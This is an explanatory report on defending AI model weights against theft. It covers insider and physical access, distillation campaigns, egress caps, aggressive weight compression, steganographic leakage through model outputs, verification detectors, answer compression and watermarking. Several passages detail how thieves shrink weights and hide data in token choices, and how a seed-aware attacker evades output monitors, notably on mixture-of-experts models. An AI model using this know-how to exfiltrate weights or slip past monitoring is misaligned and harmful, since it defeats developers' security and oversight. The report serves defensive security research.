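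The critic took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees, but the staff member also included people at partner companies who had authorised access to the weights. The staff member couldn't explain why the policy referred to access to systems instead. By this broader definition, a provider's technician who can reach the computers but isn't authorised to access the weights is still an attacker Anthropic promised to resist. The staff member believed the company was highly protected against such people too.

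The remaining technical question is how well the hardware resists someone with physical access to it. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro system so that none of its employees can read customers' data, and that outside reviewers had found no gaps in it. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access have a long history of defeating such protections. Outsiders can't tell who is right about Claude without details that Anthropic keeps confidential.

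An egress cap would help little against this kind of theft, because the provider controls the network equipment and a thief who reads a computer's memory on site doesn't need the network. Anthropic's 2025 report requires partners to have equivalent security controls, but its nine examples don't include bandwidth limits.

Anthropic has since replaced the disputed version with its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to its security goals, as it builds more of its own.

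### Theft that stays within the cap

An intruder who controls the servers may not need to move the weights. Greenblatt's main remaining worry was that attackers could run the model where it is, without the company's monitoring, and send out only the answers. A cap wouldn't prevent this, though it is less serious than losing the weights because the attackers would lose access once the company removed them. A cap also doesn't protect research ideas, which RAND notes can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

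A developer can distill another company's model without a break-in by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies spread their requests over several cloud providers and resellers, and used proxies known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions.

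Ten billion tokens of plain text is 40 GB, or 4% of a 1 TB model. Spread over a year, it averages about 0.01 Mbit/s, a thousandth of the 10 Mbit/s cap, and it leaves as ordinary answers to customers. Lowering the cap enough to stop it would shut down the service. Training on this text produces a different model with some of the original's abilities, so distillation isn't equivalent to stealing the weights, but the agencies consider it the core of these companies' AI development. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the only case involving the company's most capable class of models was distillation.

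Defences against distillation therefore have to examine who is asking and what they ask. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, comparing suspicious activity across companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altering answers could also harm legitimate customers whom the company mistakes for distillers.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, which saves bandwidth and so permits a lower cap. This helps against distillation as well as theft of the weights. The agencies report that distillers specifically seek out this reasoning to train their own models. However, customers who use the reasoning to check an answer would also lose it.

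## How compression and data hidden in model outputs weaken a cap

The theft times calculated so far are for weights sent at full size. A thief who compresses the weights before sending them needs less time under the same cap. Data hidden in the model's ordinary answers can also get past equipment that checks the format of everything leaving the zone.

### How far weights can shrink

Lossless compression shrinks model weights by only about a third. According to *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026), a technical report for the internet company Cloudflare, eight of the 16 bits in a common number format (BF16) hold only about 2.6 bits of information in trained models. The other eight are almost incompressible, so each number still needs about 10.6 bits. At 10 Mbit/s, this compression would shorten a 1 TB theft from 9.3 days to about six.

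Companies often go further and round the weights to fewer bits, but they need the result to run quickly and work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by compressing two small open-weight models, retraining them, and comparing their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

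| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion parameters) | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression with a 1.6% loss on MMLU, but more exactly it is a 13.9-fold reduction with a loss of 1.6 percentage points. The repair took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of the number used to train the original model. MMLU seems to understate the damage, though. On ordinary web text, the original model's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, compared with 40 for the repaired copy.

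The larger model did worse. At 1.52 bits per parameter it lost 22 points, and at 2.26 and 3.01 bits it scored about the same as a copy made with an existing compression method. Its repair used only 50 million tokens, so a thief who used more might recover more of the lost score.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, might shrink 160-fold. They base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not fully test what the compressed model could do. A small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee a working model. But the error tended to fall as models got larger, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously for the far larger models that companies most want to protect.

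A 16-fold reduction would turn 1 TB into 62.5 GB:

8 × 62.5 × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁷ = 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours instead of 9.3 days

In the earlier example, staff needed 12 hours to detect and stop a transfer, so they would now have only two hours to spare. Restoring the tenfold safety margin would require lowering the highest acceptable cap from 18.5 to about 1.2 Mbit/s.

The reduction in size depends heavily on the starting precision. If the 1 TB is a trillion parameters at 8 bits each, as with Kimi K2, compressing to 1.15 bits per parameter shrinks the copy only sevenfold, to 144 GB, which would take 32 hours to send.

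Compressing the weights also takes computing time on the victim's servers, which Brown and colleagues leave out of their calculation. A company can look for processor activity that customer requests don't account for, and for reads of the weights by any program other than the model server.

### Theft through ordinary answers

Brown and colleagues assume that the company inspects outgoing traffic and blocks anything that isn't a properly formatted answer. Their thief therefore uses steganography. There are usually several natural ways to word an answer, so the choice of words can carry data to a customer account that the thief controls. They estimate the number of days a theft would take as:

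T = M × c ÷ (E × N × s)

The numerator is the amount of data the thief must send. M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression (1/16 for a 16-fold reduction). The denominator is the amount the thief can send in a day. E is the number of bits each user receives daily, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can hold hidden data.

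The paper's example model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB in total. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the output for hidden data. These assumptions give the following times.

| What each user receives daily | Full-size weights | Weights at 1/32 of their size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
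| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The last column favors the thief because it is based on compressing 16-bit parameters to 1/32 of their size, or half a bit each. The smaller model had already lost eight points on MMLU at 0.58 bits per parameter. At 1.15 bits, the text-only theft would take 431 days.

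The type of output affects the speed of theft even more than compression does. Adding one image a day for each user makes the theft 51 times faster, which is another reason to keep image and video models in a separate zone.

If the chance of discovery is 0.1% each day, the text-only theft would succeed 0.2% of the time at full size and 83% of the time at 1/32 of that size. But Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they treat this chance as fixed, however active the thief is. A company might well notice 200,000 accounts that sign up together or use the service in similar ways. Identity checks and limits on new accounts would reduce N.

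### Checking answers against the model

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce s. The method relies on a company's ability to reproduce its own model's answers almost exactly. Keri Warr, a co-author, works at Anthropic.

A model computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks a token using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. The same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer. The company logs all three with each answer. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the logged answers and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position. If an intruder changed tokens to hide data, some of the logged tokens would differ from the ones the server worked out.

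Honest answers contain a few differences too, because processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group calculations. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model outputs. The verification server therefore estimates how likely an honest run with that seed would be to produce each token in the answer, and flags tokens that rounding is unlikely to explain.

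This limits how much data an intruder can hide, even one who knows how the check works. A position can carry hidden data only if more than one token would pass, and a choice between two tokens can carry one bit. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, a 1,000-token answer can hide about 20 bits without raising a flag.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 real user prompts. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the output's capacity to hide data. They assume a full capacity of about 16 bits per token, so 0.5% is 0.08 bits. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day, at 2 bytes per token, produces 500 billion tokens. At most 40 billion hidden bits, or 5 GB, could leave each day, so stealing a 1 TB model would take at least 200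 days instead of one.

That estimate assumes the weights can't be compressed. Compressing them 16-fold would cut the 200 days to 12.5, but the intruder would have to control the entire service and collect all of its answers. A thief with only 200,000 accounts would need far longer. If each token takes 4 bytes as plain text and carries 0.1 hidden bits, s in the formula used by Brown and colleagues is about 0.003 instead of 0.1, and the 431-day theft would take about 38 years.

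The paper gives two false-positive rates, below 10⁻² (1%) in its abstract and 10⁻²% (0.01%) in its list of contributions. If 0.01% of tokens are falsely flagged, about 5% of 500-token answers with no hidden data would contain a false alarm, compared with nearly all of them at 1%.

An intruder might also attack the verification server or the logs. The check works only if the server runs code that hasn't been tampered with and the logs record every answer exactly as it was sent. If intruders can predict which answers the server will check, they can hide data in the others. If they can influence the random numbers, they can send data through answers that look legitimate. The check doesn't cover other channels, such as the timing of answers. Keeping the verification server almost completely isolated would help, and is practical because it needs to send out little more than its verdicts.

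Checking an answer takes less server time than producing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once rather than one after another. The server also doesn't need to check every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. However, checking answers after they are sent can only detect theft. To prevent it, the company would have to hold every answer until it passed the check, which would delay customers.

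### Adding up the evidence

A few odd tokens are weak evidence, so the company has to combine evidence from many answers. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to do this. In a follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) first tried a rule that raises an alarm at the first token the 2025 check rates as dangerous. Over 250 answers, this rule raised a false alarm on at least 98% of honest streams from each of four models. It also never detected an attacker who didn't know the seed, because that attacker chose only tokens the model ranked highly.

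They then tested a detector calibrated on trusted answers to estimate how often honest differences occur and how large they are. The detector keeps a running total of the evidence of tampering, which each new answer can raise or lower, and triggers an alarm once the total passes a limit. If the service keeps behaving as it did during calibration, the chance that the detector ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs. It caught the attacker who lacked the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised no false alarms in the tests.

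An attacker who knows the seed can limit the changes to places where rounding might explain them. On Qwen3-32B, the detector caught this attacker at 0.026 hidden bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it failed to detect a faster leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. That model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it produced about three times as many differences as Qwen3-32B when no data was hidden. The other mixture-of-experts model in the test was almost as hard to monitor. This could be a serious weakness, since many large models use the same design. However, four models are too few to establish that the design is the cause.

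Even 0.030 bits per token is too slow for most bulk thefts, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or about 30 answers of the average length in that test. Output checks therefore protect model weights much better than they protect keys.

The company can make the attacker's job harder by keeping the seed away from the server that runs the model and by withholding the token probabilities that some services return with each answer. The attackers' receivers in the test needed those probabilities to recover the data, though other methods might not. Calibration, like any baseline, has to be done while the server is known to be clean.

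Reducing the honest differences would help more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the remaining hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token and argues that exactly reproducible answers could push it towards zero. Exact reproduction is already possible when the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same, but a busy service would have to give up some flexibility to keep them constant.

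### Compressing answers so that the cap can be lower

The defender can also use compression, shrinking legitimate answers to fit under a lower cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of doing this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*.

One method resembles Greenblatt's proposal to send only corrections to a small model's predictions. It reduced the text of real chatbot conversations to 18% of its original size, and to 9% with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on particular topics. The answer arrives unchanged only if the copies of the small model inside and outside the zone make identical predictions. A rounding difference early in an answer could garble everything after it.

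Asking the model to rewrite its answer briefly before compression reduced the answer to about 3% of its original size on mathematics and programming problems. The customer then no longer receives the original wording and might lose an explanation they needed.

The most extreme method sends ten bits. A small model outside the zone drafts an answer, asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and revises the draft using the stronger model's replies. The stronger model can work out the questions for itself, so only the replies, one bit each, cross the boundary. Among problems that the small model had failed but a stronger one could solve, this corrected 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But the small model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and on one set of competition problems it did better. Much of the improvement therefore came from the small model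 checking its work rather than from the stronger model's knowledge.

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about the research, estimates how long a cap could delay the theft of a 1 TB model from a service that normally sends out 1 TB of text a day. The last column applies a 16-fold reduction in the size of the weights.

| How answers leave the zone | Time to steal 1 TB | With 16-fold compression of the weights |
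|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| Compressed by a general model | 5 days | 7.5 hours |
| Compressed with topic adapters | 10 days | 15 hours |
| Rewritten briefly and compressed | 20 days | 30 hours |
| As ten yes-or-no replies | 250 days | 16 days |

The last row is hypothetical, because the question method fails too often for production use. In the other rows, a thief who shrinks the weights 16-fold cancels most or all of the time the company gains by compressing its answers. The starting figures are also rough. One commenter estimated that a model's size and a data centre's daily output could each be anywhere from 1 to 10 TB.

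Adapters are much harder to protect with a cap because they are small. In the post's example, a customer runs a public model with a private 100 MB adapter and sends out 1 GB a day. A thief using the whole allowance could take the adapter in 2.4 hours. Rewriting and compressing the answers would lengthen that to about two days.

Another commenter objected that a thief using the whole allowance would crowd out customers and be noticed. The respondent agreed and added that a thief using 10% of the traffic would need ten times as long. So in practice, the spare capacity under the cap matters more than the cap.

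In the earlier example of a service averaging 4 Mbit/s under a 10 Mbit/s cap, a thief could use the remaining 6 Mbit/s on average without displacing any answers, provided they slowed down at busy times. Stealing 1 TB this way would take 15 days, but a copy compressed 16-fold would take 23 hours. The daily limit of 50 GB leaves 7 GB a day spare, so even the compressed copy would take about nine days. A tight daily limit may therefore protect the weights better than a lower peak rate.

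### Making weights harder to steal or easier to trace

Brown and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to have less regular weights, which made it 3% to 10% harder to compress. A 10% larger copy would add less than an hour and a half to the 14-hour theft. That is a short delay for a method that requires extra training on every model, although better methods may exist.

Their second defence keeps changing the weights, as Greenblatt's does by regularly reordering a model's internal units. They found that a thief can undermine this defence by converting pieces from different periods into a common form. They then recovered a useful version of one layer with little training, but rebuilding a whole model at once was much harder. Changing the weights may therefore still make theft more difficult, but a company shouldn't rely on it to prevent theft.

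*CloakLM* (2026) moves the weights around in the processor's memory instead of changing their values. This defends against thieves who read the memory or the data passing between chips, a particular concern when the weights run on someone else's hardware. The paper reports that the method makes the weights substantially harder to reconstruct and does not slow the model. An intruder who controls the serving software could presumably still find the weights, because that software has to use them.

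Brown and colleagues consider forensic watermarks the most promising of the defences they tested. A forensic watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the weights that identifies a particular copy. Their watermark held 128 bits, enough to record when and where the copy was in use, and took a tenth of a second to add to one layer. Investigators who later obtained the stolen weights could use the mark to work out which server to examine and to narrow down the date of the theft, even if the company's logs had expired.

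The researchers recovered the watermark's whole message after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Repairing the heavily compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model used a billion tokens, far more than in this test, so the result doesn't establish that a watermark would survive that kind of theft. Reading the watermark also requires access to the weights, which a spy service running a stolen model in private has no reason to give.
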